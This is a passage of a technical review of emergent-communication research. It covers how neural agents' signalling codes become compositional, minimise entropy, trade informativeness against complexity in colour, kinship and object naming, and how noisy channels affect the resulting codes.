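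Compositional codes did have a clear advantage when a new listener had to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues fixed the speakers whose codes generalised well and trained new listeners from scratch. These are the rank correlations with positional disentanglement:

| New listener | Speed of learning | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Same type, a tenth as many hidden units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
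| Feed-forward network | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The correlations mostly held for other channels but tended to weaken as messages grew longer. When messages had 12 symbols from an alphabet of 50, positional disentanglement no longer predicted how fast new listeners learned. Li and Bowling had earlier found that new listeners also learned hand-made compositional codes faster, which makes it more likely that the structure itself helps the listener.

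### Common meanings and irregular signals

If compositional codes are easier to learn, a code that passes through a chain of learners should become more compositional. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, studied such chains when some meanings occurred more often than others. Meanings and signals were both strings of 16 bits. In each generation, a new network learned from its tutor's signals for a sample of 320 meanings, out of 65,536 possible ones. It also practised turning a separate sample of meanings into signals and back, and then became the next tutor.

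When all meanings were equally common, the code became almost perfectly compositional within about 20 generations, although the channel had no spare messages. The pupils had an advantage over agents in a signalling game because their tutors gave them examples of an existing code.

When the frequencies of whole meanings followed a power law, the code still became compositional by about generation 30, but the most common meanings were the last to follow its rules. De Ponte and colleagues compare them to irregular forms of common verbs, such as "am" and "were", which people hear often enough to memorise. Every signal had the same length, so frequency could affect a signal's regularity but not its length.

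When the power law applied to individual bits instead, pupils almost never reproduced their tutors' signals exactly, and the compositionality score stayed around 0.4 out of 1. The most common bit was 1 half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and the rarest about 3% of the time, so a pupil would see a 1 in the rarest position in only about 10 of its 320 examples. Only the few most common bits had fairly regular signals.

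## How much information messages carry, with and without a price on it

The width of a channel limits how much information agents can exchange, but they may exchange much less. Message length is a poor guide to the amount. In the 2019 game with 1,000 inputs, messages of nearly 30 symbols carried only about 7.5 bits on average. Almost every input had its own message, so the messages had about the same entropy as the inputs.

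In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) measured how much information agents send when the training objective doesn't penalize it. In successful runs, the messages carried little more information than the task required. Other researchers have added an explicit penalty, either to make codes more like human naming systems or to suit a channel with limited bandwidth.

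### A number that the listener partly knows

In the first game, Guess Number, the speaker sees a number from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits, and all numbers are equally likely. The listener sees the last k digits, receives one symbol from an alphabet of 1,024, and then has to output all eight digits.

If k is 5, the listener lacks three digits, so eight different messages are enough. The speaker could also give each of the 256 numbers its own message. Both codes allow perfect play with one symbol per message, so they score equally on the training objective. The message entropy is 3 bits for the first code and 8 bits for the second.

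Kharitonov and colleagues derive the limits on message entropy from a chain of inequalities:

H(number) ≥ H(message) ≥ H(message | known digits) ≥ H(output | known digits) ≈ 8 − k

- A trained speaker always sends the same message for the same number, so the messages cannot vary more than the numbers do.
- Learning the known digits cannot increase the average uncertainty about the message.
- Once the known digits are fixed, the listener's output depends only on the message, so it cannot vary more than the message does.
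- A successful listener outputs the right number, and 8 − k of its digits were unknown.

Message entropy must therefore lie between 8 − k and 8 bits.

The researchers trained agents with Gumbel-Softmax, REINFORCE, and a hybrid in which the speaker uses a form of REINFORCE and the listener learns by backpropagation. They analysed only runs with more than 99% accuracy. More than half of the runs with Gumbel-Softmax and the hybrid reached this level, but only about a fifth of the runs with REINFORCE did.

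In these runs, message entropy rose with each digit hidden from the listener and stayed close to the minimum of 8 − k under all three methods, even though REINFORCE and the hybrid included an exploration reward that favours higher entropy. The pattern held when the agents could send several symbols instead of one, but entropy rose further above the minimum as the number of possible messages grew. Later work has questioned how strictly agents minimise entropy.

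In some runs, entropy began above the minimum and fell during training without any loss of accuracy. In others, it began too low and rose to about the level the task required. Agents starting with a simple code and stopping as soon as it works could explain the second group of runs but not the first. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of coordination, since each additional message is another convention that both agents have to learn. In the example with three hidden digits, a listener sees each message 32 times as often if the code has 8 messages instead of 256.

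The pattern did not hold when k was 8. The listener already knew the whole number, so the messages did not need to carry any information, yet their entropy was well above zero. To test whether the listener used the messages, the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the numbers. The listener's accuracy barely changed, which means it was ignoring them. When the listener ignores the messages, the agents have nothing to coordinate, and nothing pushes the speaker to simplify its code. High message entropy is therefore not evidence of communication unless the listener's behaviour depends on the messages.

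### Blended symbols and handwritten digits

Message entropy also depended on the temperature used in Gumbel-Softmax training. Higher temperatures blend the symbols more during training, but in testing the speaker always sent a single symbol. Across temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, agents trained at lower temperatures consistently developed codes with lower entropy.

The second game used pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. The listener had to name the picture's class without seeing the picture. The class was the remainder when the two-digit number was divided by the number of classes, so with ten classes, 47 and 87 both belong to class 7. The minimum entropy ranged from 1 bit for two classes to 6.6 bits for 100, and the alphabet allowed up to 10 bits.

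About 80% of runs with Gumbel-Softmax succeeded, and their message entropy was usually close to the minimum. Kharitonov and colleagues infer that the speaker classified the picture and sent the class, instead of sending a fuller description for the listener to classify. Entropy stayed low when they gave the listener two more layers, which suggests that the result wasn't due to the listener being too weak to classify anything.

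This tendency can make a code harder to interpret. In an earlier experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni, agents had to tell apart pairs of photographs from about 500 categories, such as cats and dogs. Naming the category would take about 9 bits, but the agents developed a code for low-level properties of the images. Kharitonov and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because a property such as average brightness can separate most pairs with only a few bits. A designer who wants messages to name categories needs a task that agents cannot solve with less information.

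### Resistance to wrong labels and altered pictures

A channel that carries little information might also make it harder for agents to memorise errors in their training data. Kharitonov and colleagues tested this in the ten-class digit game by randomly shuffling the training labels, so the agents could succeed only by memorising each picture's label. For comparison, they trained networks in which the speaker's output fed straight into the listener. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

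| Connection between the agents | Accuracy on the shuffled training labels |
|---|---|
| Direct | Almost 100% within 150 passes through the data |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 10 | 80% within 200 passes |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | Well below 20% after 200 passes |

When only half of the labels were shuffled, all the networks first learned the correct labels and reached about 97% accuracy on test pictures. With more training, the directly connected networks and the agents at temperature 10 began to memorise the random labels, and their test accuracy fell. The agents at temperature 1 did not memorise them, and their test accuracy stayed high.

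The researchers added a layer to either the speaker or the listener to check that the channel was responsible. A listener can use extra capacity to memorise labels only if the messages distinguish individual pictures. The extra layer helped about equally in either agent at the higher temperature, but at the lower temperature it helped much more in the speaker, as the researchers had predicted. The same bottleneck would presumably also make it harder for agents to learn genuine exceptions.

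The researchers also altered each picture slightly in the direction that most increased the listener's error. Agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 lost less accuracy than those trained at 1 or 10, and less than the directly connected networks. Replacing the random draw with an ordinary softmax during the attack made almost no difference, so the randomness was not protecting the agents by making that direction harder to find. But the attack took only one step, and the agents might do worse against a stronger one.

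### The information bottleneck and colour names

In Guess Number, the task fixes how much information the listener needs. Naming systems leave more choice about how much information to convey, because a finer distinction may improve communication only slightly. For example, most languages distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother.

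The information bottleneck expresses this choice as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, describe how Zaslavsky and colleagues applied it to human colour names in 2018. The data came from the World Color Survey, which recorded names for 330 colour chips in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. The best naming system minimises

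I(M;W) − β · I(U;W)

Here U is the colour, W is the word, and M is the speaker's perception of the colour, which the model represents as a distribution over similar shades. The first term is the system's complexity, the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker perceived. The second is its accuracy, the number of bits a word carries about the colour itself. A system with one word for everything has a complexity of 0 bits. If all the chips are equally common, a system with a different word for each has a complexity of log₂ 330, or 8.4 bits.

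The word depends on the colour only through the speaker's perception, so accuracy cannot exceed complexity. So if β is 1 or less, no system can do better than one that uses a single word for every colour. As β rises, the best system makes finer distinctions. Solving the problem for each β gives a curve of the greatest possible accuracy at each level of complexity.

Human colour-naming systems lie close to this curve, but only along a short stretch near the low-complexity end, where β is between 1 and 1.14. Being close to the curve makes a system efficient, but the theory does not explain why languages fall on this stretch.

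### Agents that name colours

Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents to play a discrimination game with the same 330 colour chips. The speaker saw a target colour and sent one of 1,024 words, and the listener had to choose between the target and a distractor. The researchers varied the minimum distance between the two colours. At the 50th percentile, for example, the two colours had to be at least as far apart as the median pair of chips.

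In 60 successful games, the agents' naming systems were about as close to the theoretical curve as human ones. Their complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, within the human range, although the training objective did not include complexity. This simplicity reduced their success slightly. The researchers showed that better play was possible by grouping the colours with a clustering algorithm and increasing the number of groups until the resulting names allowed perfect play.

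| Minimum distance between colours | Success of the best agents | Complexity of their code | Complexity needed for perfect play by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 95.5% | 2.50 bits | 5.39 bits |
| 50th percentile | 98.8% | 2.68 bits | 3.75 bits |
| 80th percentile | 98.8% | 2.24 bits | 3.12 bits |

In the hardest version, the agents made a mistake in about one game in 22 with a code that carried less than half as much information. They never settled on only two words, even when two were enough for perfect play. Two-word systems are also very rare in human languages, and the researchers could not explain why either the agents or people avoid them.

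As in the digit game, discrete messages seem to have kept the codes simple. When Chaabouni and colleagues made messages more continuous, the naming systems became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. Larger networks alone did not make the systems more complex, and with a discrete channel they even helped the agents simplify their code. This contradicts the idea that agents use simple codes because they lack the capacity for complex ones.

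*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many highly efficient colour naming systems do not closely resemble any human one. When each generation of networks learned from the previous generation and also had to communicate, the systems became efficient and tended towards the human ones. Neither learning alone nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

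### Family terms and a simpler bound

Le, Lindeman and Alhama, in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, adapted the information bottleneck to words for relatives. People do not confuse their mother with their aunt in the way they might confuse two shades of green, so the researchers dropped the separate variable for perception. Complexity C is then the mutual information between relative and word. Information loss L is the average of −log q(u|w), where q(u|w) is the probability that the listener assigns to the correct relative u after the word w. They prove that

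L = H(U) − C + average KL(ideal listener ‖ actual listener)

where H(U) is the entropy of the relatives that people talk about. The ideal listener knows how the speaker uses each word and how often each relative comes up. The last term cannot be negative, so L is at least H(U) − C.

Suppose a speaker uses "brother" equally often for an elder and a younger brother, and never mentions anyone else. H(U) is then 1 bit, C is 0 and the smallest possible loss is 1 bit. A listener who gives each brother a probability of 0.5 achieves this minimum. A listener who gives the elder brother 0.9 has an average loss of 1.74 bits, 0.74 bits above the minimum.

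The equation is the same split into information loss and co-adaptation loss as in the first section, because H(U) − C equals H(U|W), the uncertainty that remains after the ideal listener hears the word. Distance from the optimal curve therefore depends only on how well the listener understands the speaker. A language that used the same word for grandfathers and nieces would count as optimal if its listeners understood it. Optimality is thus a much weaker sign of human-like naming here than in the colour studies, where confusing similar colours matters less than confusing very different ones.

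Le and colleagues estimated how often English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese speakers mention each of 32 relatives by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. They then trained neural agents to pick out relatives in a family tree with one-word messages. The agents' systems were closer to the optimal curve than a simulated human system in which the listener changed 1% of its decisions at random. Le and colleagues assumed that error rate rather than measuring it in real listeners.

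The agents' complexity kept rising in training as they learned to distinguish more relatives, so the researchers selected the point where the agents' accuracy was closest to that of the human system. They describe this early stopping as a limit on complexity. Accuracy and complexity are closely related near the curve, so the resemblance to human languages is partly a result of this selection.

Vocabulary size limited accuracy more firmly. With 16 words for 32 equally common relatives, a listener can correctly identify at most one relative per word, or 50% overall, and the agents achieved roughly that. With 32 words or more, accuracy rose to at least 80%.

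### Separate weights for success, understanding and complexity

The agents in these studies received no explicit price on information. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, added one, together with a separate reward for informativeness. Their agents maximise

λ_U · (success at the task) − λ_I · (distance between what the speaker meant and what the listener understood) − λ_C · I(x;c)

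where x is the speaker's input, c is its message, and the three weights λ are set by the designer. The researchers call success at the task utility. To measure informativeness, they add a decoder that tries to reconstruct the speaker's input from the message, whatever the task is.

The most useful code for a task can differ from the most informative one. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the example of a passenger who has two words to help an inattentive driver go straight. If only the task matters, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver has to infer the angle of the steering wheel as accurately as possible, the best words divide the circle into halves, such as left and right. If all angles are equally likely and 20 degrees out of 360 count as straight, the first code carries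 0.31 bits and the second carries 1 bit. The second code is worse for keeping the car straight but more useful for other tasks, such as giving directions.

The method, called VQ-VIB, uses a codebook of learned vectors as its words. The speaker turns an input into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, draws a point z from it, and sends the codebook vector closest to z. Choosing the closest vector cannot add information, so

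I(x;c) ≤ I(x;z) ≤ average KL(speaker's distribution for x ‖ standard Gaussian)

Training penalises the last quantity, which is easier to calculate than I(x;c) and resembles the divergence term in the beta-VAE view of signalling games. The codebook stays the same size, but the speaker uses fewer of its words when the penalty is higher.

Tucker and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated space where a speaker directs a listener to a target. The agents learned faster and did better at the task when informativeness had a higher weight. A higher penalty on complexity led the speaker to divide the space into fewer regions, so the listener stopped farther from the target. VQ-VIB agents got closer to the target than two other types of agent that used discrete messages with the same number of bits. With 100 codebook vectors instead of 9, they did nearly as well as agents that could send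 any vector.

They then used the 330 colours, keeping the weight on informativeness fixed and gradually changing the penalty on complexity. This produced a series of naming systems from fine to coarse. For each human language, they found the most similar system in the series.

| Naming systems | Average difference from human languages | Average distance from the optimal curve |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, varying price on complexity | 0.16 | 0.03 |
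| Ordinary discrete symbols, varying price on complexity | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB, utility only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Theoretical optimum | 0.18 | 0 |

Lower is better in both columns. The agents with ordinary discrete symbols matched human languages as well as VQ-VIB did, so the improvement came from the objective, not the codebook. Part of the improvement may come from having systems that run from coarse to fine, since these are more likely to include a good match for each of 110 languages than the narrow range that utility alone produced.

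The codebook did make messages easier to interpret in one respect. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), the workshop version of the study, compared the distance between two messages with the distance between the colours they described. The squared correlation was 0.97 for VQ-VIB and 0.76 for ordinary symbols. A person who knew the colours of a few codebook vectors could therefore make a good guess at the colour of a nearby vector.

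The weight on informativeness also affects how well a code works outside its training task. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* reports that increasing this weight improved performance on harder tasks and on new kinds of input.

### Names for objects in photographs

*Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) applied the same objective to 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes, a larger and less orderly set than the colours. English speakers had named one object in each photograph, and the most common names for these objects included about 400 different words or phrases. The agents never saw these names. In training, both agents saw two objects from a photograph, and the listener had to choose the one the speaker meant. The researchers then tested the agents'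 vocabulary by having the speaker name each object on its own.

They trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights and a codebook of 3,000 words. The first three rows below each put all the weight on one goal, and the last shows the combination that best matched English.

| Weights | Correct choices | Reconstruction error | Difference from English in vocabulary size | Mismatch with English naming |
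|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 95% | 20 | 559 words | 0.84 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.13 | 1,687 words | 0.60 |
| Low complexity only | 58% | 0.32 | 381 words | 0.99 |
| Best match (0.005, 0.98 and 0.015) | 72% | 0.23 | 22 words | 0.55 |

The mismatch score runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Agents trained only for utility played the game best, but their words had little stable meaning outside it. Agents trained only for informativeness used far too many words, many of which covered just a few objects. Agents trained only to reduce complexity used the same word for everything.

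Informativeness alone reduced the mismatch to 0.60, which was most of the improvement in alignment. The small penalty on complexity mainly reduced the vocabulary to a human size, and it probably also accounts for much of the fall in correct choices from 83% to 72%. Gualdoni and colleagues note that people who can use only single words also fall short of the highest possible success in this task. The three weights do not measure the relative importance of the goals, because each goal has a different scale.

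With a mismatch of 0.55, a person is still far from being able to read the code. The agents had words that roughly corresponded to "giraffe" and "train", but they also made distinctions that English lacks, especially among unusual examples. For typical objects the mismatch fell to 0.45. The researchers chose the best weights by comparing the results with English, so a designer without human names for comparison would not know which weights to use. The network that processed the photographs had learned from images with category labels, although the researchers consider its influence negligible.

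### Teams that share a narrow channel

For some teams of agents, bandwidth is a physical limit and human-like naming is not a goal. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) introduced IMAC, which applies the information bottleneck to messages among several agents. The messages are lists of real numbers, and training rewards success at the task while penalising the messages' divergence from a fixed Gaussian distribution. The paper compares IMAC with methods that save bandwidth in other ways, such as deciding which agents may communicate.

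IMAC represents a bandwidth limit by the variance of a Gaussian distribution. This works because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance σ², equal to ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Reducing the variance from 4 to 1 therefore lowers the maximum entropy of each number in the message by 1 bit, if the numbers keep the same precision.

IMAC controls how much information a message contains, but not where in the message it is. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) identifies this as a weakness when the connection lets only the first part of a message through. IMAC produces all the numbers in a message at once, so the first few are no more likely to be useful than the rest. The newer method produces them in order and trains the agents to act on the first part alone, much as LazImpa's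 impatient listener encourages the speaker to put information early.

### When inputs become harder after training

A code that carries only what its training task required may fail when the task becomes harder. The word "dog", for example, is enough to identify a picture among cars and aeroplanes but not among other dogs. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) tested this with four sets of images.

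The agents trained with messages of three or four symbols from an alphabet of ten, and with 32 candidate images per round. In the tests, the listener chose among 100 candidates. Two of the harder tests used pictures with two digits or two shapes, while the training pictures had only one. The other two used ordinary photographs, but the candidates were much more alike.

Accuracy fell by about half or more in most cases. For agents trained with REINFORCE, for example, it fell from 86.9% to 25.7% on the digits and from 85.8% to 30.9% on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The ImageNet result is better evidence that the messages caused the drop, because only the choice of candidates changed in that test. With the digits, the agents also had to process an unfamiliar kind of picture.

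The channel had enough capacity, since four symbols from an alphabet of ten allow 10,000 messages, but the speakers had learned to use those messages for the differences that mattered in training. None of the methods tested put an explicit penalty on information, so this failure can occur without one. Samiei and colleagues point out that VQ-VIB also fixes its balance between informativeness and complexity during training, though they did not include it in their comparison.

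Their remedy lets the speaker revise its code before it sends a message. The speaker first learns by playing the game with itself, so it has its own component for interpreting messages. During a test, it uses this component to check whether a message would distinguish the target from the other candidates, and adjusts the part of its network that generates messages, while the listener stays unchanged. The speaker can also send longer messages than it did in training.

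| Images | Ordinary test | Harder test | Harder test, longer messages only | Harder test, adapted speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.1% | 42.0% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Coloured shapes | 88.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet | 89.7% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 71.1% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 89.3% | 49.7% | 50.4% | 66.5% |

Longer messages alone helped little, except with the digits, because the speaker had never learned to use the extra symbols. Adaptation recovered between a fifth and three-fifths of the lost accuracy. Too many adjustments made the results worse, probably because the speaker began to fit its messages to its own interpretation rather than the listener's.

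The adapted speaker had an advantage in these tests because it used the other candidates, which the ordinary speakers ignored. When it adapted to the harder images in general, instead of to each set of candidates, accuracy was still 69.4% on ImageNet but only 57.9% on COCO. Adaptation also takes much more computation. In a separate timing test, adapting to each set of candidates increased the time per message from 0.15 to 44 milliseconds for the digits and from 0.19 to 7.6 milliseconds for ImageNet.

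## Altered symbols and compositional codes

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the listener received exactly what the speaker sent. If the channel sometimes replaces one symbol with another, codes that were equally good without noise may no longer be, because some lead to worse mistakes than others. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues proved in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases In The Emergence* (2021) that under certain conditions the best codes for such a channel are compositional. They credit the idea that noise drives the emergence of communication to the biologists Martin Nowak and David Krakauer, who argued in 1999 that errors in signalling favour combining sounds into words.

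### From confusable signals to words

Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, connect this argument to information theory. They start with animals that have one signal for each object. An animal's fitness is the number of objects it can communicate, each weighted by the probability that the listener identifies it. Adding signals lets the animal communicate more objects but makes the signals easier to confuse.

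Suppose the signals are points on a line of length 1, and the similarity of two signals is exp(−α × distance). The probability of hearing signal i as signal j is their similarity divided by the total similarity of i to all the signals, including itself. Fitness cannot exceed 1 + α/2, however many signals there are. If α is 10, the limit is 6, and six evenly spaced signals have a fitness of 4.8, while eleven have a fitness of 5.6. When some objects matter more than others, extra signals can even lower fitness by making the signals for important objects harder to recognise.

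Words remove this limit because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so a vocabulary can consist only of strings that are hard to confuse. According to Shannon's noisy coding theorem, for any rate R below the channel's capacity, there are codes with about 2^(Rn) words of length n whose error probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. Longer words can therefore increase fitness without limit.

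This argument explains why words have parts, but not why the parts should have meanings. Shannon's proof chooses the words at random, so similar words need not have similar meanings. Plotkin and Nowak's measure of fitness also treats all mistakes alike. A listener who takes "leopard" to mean "lion" scores no better than one who takes it to mean "snake".

### Sixteen objects and two symbols

An example shows why credit for near misses matters. There are 16 objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, and 16 possible messages, each made of two symbols from an alphabet of four. The channel changes each symbol with probability 0.1, and the other three symbols are equally likely replacements. The listener looks up whatever message arrives.

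In a compositional code, one symbol gives the colour and the other gives the shape. Each altered symbol causes one wrong feature, so the listener gets 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 features wrong on average.

Now suppose the code assigns messages to objects at random. At least one symbol changes in 19% of messages, and the listener then picks one of the other 15 objects. Six of these share a feature with the right object and nine share none, so the average mistake involves (6 × 1 + 9 × 2)/15 = 1.6 wrong features. The listener therefore gets an average of 0.19 × 1.6 = 0.30 features wrong per message.

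An orderly code can do even worse. One such code arranges the 16 objects in a four-by-four grid where no row or column repeats a colour or a shape, and uses the first symbol for the row and the second for the column. Changing either symbol alone then makes both features wrong.

| Result | Compositional code | Random code, on average | Row-and-column code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 81% | 81% | 81% |
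| One feature wrong | 18% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Both features wrong | 1% | 11.4% | 18.3% |
| Average number of wrong features | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The compositional code has an advantage over the other two only if partly correct answers earn some credit, and otherwise all three are equally good.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kuciński and colleagues' theorem covers the general case. It makes these assumptions:

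- Objects have at least two features, and every feature has as many values as there are symbols in the alphabet.
- Every message has one symbol per feature.
- The speaker sees the features directly, and the listener reverses the speaker's code exactly.
- The channel replaces each symbol independently with probability ε, choosing equally among the other symbols.
- ε is above 0 and below (a − 1)/a, where a is the size of the alphabet.

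The loss is the average of H(number of wrong features), where H is non-negative and strictly increasing. Among codes that give every object its own message, those with the lowest loss are exactly the compositional ones, in which each feature controls one position in the message. In the 16-object example, 1,152 of the about 21 trillion such codes are compositional.

Requiring H to be strictly increasing rules out all-or-nothing scoring, because two wrong features must incur a larger penalty than one. The upper limit on ε is 0.75 for four symbols. At that level, each symbol is equally likely to arrive whatever the speaker sends, so the message carries no information.

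The proof swaps two messages, much like the proof that the shortest code obeys the law of abbreviation. If distances from an object's message to other messages don't match distances from that object to other objects, some message that is easily confused with the object's own stands for a very different object, while a less easily confused message stands for a more similar one. Swapping these two messages makes the more likely mistake less serious, which lowers the loss for the original object. A compositional code minimizes the loss for every object at once, so it remains optimal regardless of how often each object occurs, whereas the best message lengths depend on those frequencies.

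The experiments used a different loss, which adds the cross-entropy for colour to the cross-entropy for shape. This loss also favours compositional codes, because it scores the two features separately. With 10% noise and equally common objects, an ideal listener's uncertainties about colour and shape add up to 1.25 bits under the compositional code and 1.98 bits under the row-and-column code. If the loss instead scored the identity of the whole object, the uncertainty would be 1.25 bits under every one-to-one code.

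### Agents that describe coloured shapes

Earlier methods encouraged compositional codes by periodically resetting the networks' weights, which also adds randomness to training. In an earlier workshop paper, *Emergence of compositional language in communication through noisy channel*, Kuciński, Kołodziej and Miłoś tried a noisy channel without such resets.

In the 2021 experiments, the speaker saw a computer-generated picture of an object in one of four colours and one of four shapes. It sent two symbols from an alphabet of five, which allows 25 messages for 16 kinds of object. The listener had one output for colour and another for shape. Kuciński and colleagues trained the agents with Gumbel-Softmax and added a loss term to encourage one-to-one codes. They ran each noise level 100 times on two sets of pictures. The first was Shapes3D, the coloured shapes also used to test CELEBI.

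| Noise in training | Topographic similarity, Shapes3D | Accuracy, Shapes3D | Topographic similarity, second set | Accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 6% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 12% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
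| 30% | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A random one-to-one code would average at most about 0.2, so the codes were already quite compositional without noise. Noise of 10% to 12% made them more compositional but lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. Above about 16% noise, both scores fell. The theorem sets no such limit, but it only identifies the best code and does not show that networks will find it. Kuciński and colleagues suggest that very weak noise has too little effect compared with the other sources of randomness in training, while strong noise prevents learning.

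The drop in accuracy probably reflects what the agents had learned, because the tests seem to have used unaltered messages. In a version with eight available symbols, accuracy was still 0.98 at 14% noise, although at that rate both symbols in a message would arrive intact only 74% of the time.

Some runs avoided the trade-off. At 16% noise, the 47 runs with accuracy above 0.9 had an average topographic similarity of 0.96. But these were the successful half of the runs, so a designer would have to train several pairs of agents to get one like them.

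### Spare messages and a late start

The cost of noise depended heavily on the number of spare messages:

| Alphabet | Possible messages | Similarity and accuracy without noise | Highest similarity with noise | Accuracy at that noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 symbols | 16 | 0.74 and 0.71 | 0.76, at 6% noise | 0.65 |
| 5 symbols | 25 | 0.79 and 0.97 | 0.87, at 10% noise | 0.89 |
| 8 symbols | 64 | 0.79 and 0.98 | 0.88, at 24% noise | 0.93 |

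With four symbols, the gain was well within the margin of error. The theorem covers only channels like this one, with exactly as many symbols as values, so the clearest experimental support comes from channels it doesn't cover. The poor accuracy without noise fits the earlier finding that agents need more messages than inputs.

With eight symbols, 14% noise raised topographic similarity to 0.84 with no loss of accuracy. Weaker noise, between 2% and 6%, lowered similarity from 0.79 to about 0.74.

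Starting the noise later also helped. When 15% noise began after 200 training updates, topographic similarity and accuracy were both 0.85. When it began after 2,700 of the 200,000 updates, topographic similarity was 0.90 and accuracy was 0.91. LazImpa's length penalty also comes late, which lets agents establish a working code first.

Longer messages tolerated less noise. With three features and three symbols, topographic similarity peaked at 0.80 with noise of about 8%, while accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.81. With four of each, 2% noise raised similarity from 0.68 to 0.74 and accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83, but accuracy dropped quickly with more noise. At 10% noise, a two-symbol message arrives intact 81% of the time and a four-symbol message only 66% of the time, which may be why the useful range of noise shrinks as messages get longer.

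The benefit also depended on how the noise entered training. In the main experiments, the channel changed the speaker's symbol probabilities before drawing a symbol. When Kuciński and colleagues instead scrambled symbols after the draw, topographic similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.80 at best, too small a difference to be meaningful. At only 1.5% noise, it fell to 0.63 and accuracy fell to 0.80. Noise at that level would alter at most 3% of two-symbol messages, so it must have disrupted learning in some other way. This seriously limits the general claim that noise promotes compositional codes, because the two channels alter messages in much the same way.

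### Which features the code describes

The paper's other claim is that compositional codes need suitable biases in the data and the training method. Noise cannot determine which features a code should describe.

In Code B from the first section, the second symbol names the shape by a rule that reverses for blue objects, so the code is not compositional in terms of colour and shape. But *c* always means "red circle or blue square" and *d* always means "red square or blue circle". If this grouping counts as a feature, the code is perfectly compositional.

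Kuciński and colleagues state this point as a short theorem. If all combinations of features are equally common, rearranging them leaves their frequencies unchanged. A learner therefore cannot tell from frequencies alone whether the real features are colour and shape or some other pair of groupings. A preference for colour and shape must come from something else, such as the loss, the networks or the way the objects look.

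The proof requires balanced data. Suppose half of all objects are red and a tenth are circles, independently of colour. Colour is then independent of shape but not of the odd grouping in code B, because 10% of red objects and 90% of blue ones belong to "red circle or blue square". A learner that looks for independent features could use this difference.

Kuciński and colleagues shuffled the labels to test how much the listener's outputs matter. They randomly assigned each combination of colour and shape a new pair of labels, which the listener had to name instead. A label might cover a red cube, a green sphere and two other unrelated objects. Without noise, topographic similarity to the new labels was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the real features. With 12% to 14% noise, it reached 0.87, as high as with the real features.

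This is the strongest evidence for both parts of the claim. Noise had a much larger effect when the pictures were less helpful to the agents, and the resulting code reflected whatever features the loss rewarded. Although such a code scores high, a person could not read it by looking for colour and shape, and would need a table of its arbitrary labels.

The experiments did not include a listener with a single output for all 16 combinations. Including one would have directly tested whether noise can produce a compositional code when the loss does not separate the features.

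Kuciński and colleagues also tested the role of visual structure by cutting the 64-pixel-wide pictures into square tiles and shuffling them. Without noise, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.95 with 32-pixel tiles, 0.79 with 16-pixel tiles and 0.53 with 8-pixel tiles. Some noise still raised topographic similarity in each case. They take this as evidence that the speaker's ability to recognise shapes helps but is not the only relevant bias.

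With the smallest tiles and 10% noise, topographic similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but accuracy fell to 0.25. Shuffling small tiles destroys shapes and preserves colours, so the agents may have stopped describing shape. A code that names only the colour would get both features right a quarter of the time. Its topographic similarity would be 0.69 under the formula that the researchers use for random codes, which includes pairs of identical objects. Positional disentanglement rose to 0.97, because that measure excludes a position that never varies. A higher score can therefore result from a code that omits a feature. Such an omission cannot explain the gains in the main experiment, where similarity rose well above 0.69.

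Noise did not make the agents good at describing new combinations either. Kuciński and colleagues trained agents with 10% noise and left four of the 16 combinations out of training. Messages for those four did not follow the code's pattern until the agents had trained on the full set, though most of the improvement came within about 50 updates.

### When redundancy works better

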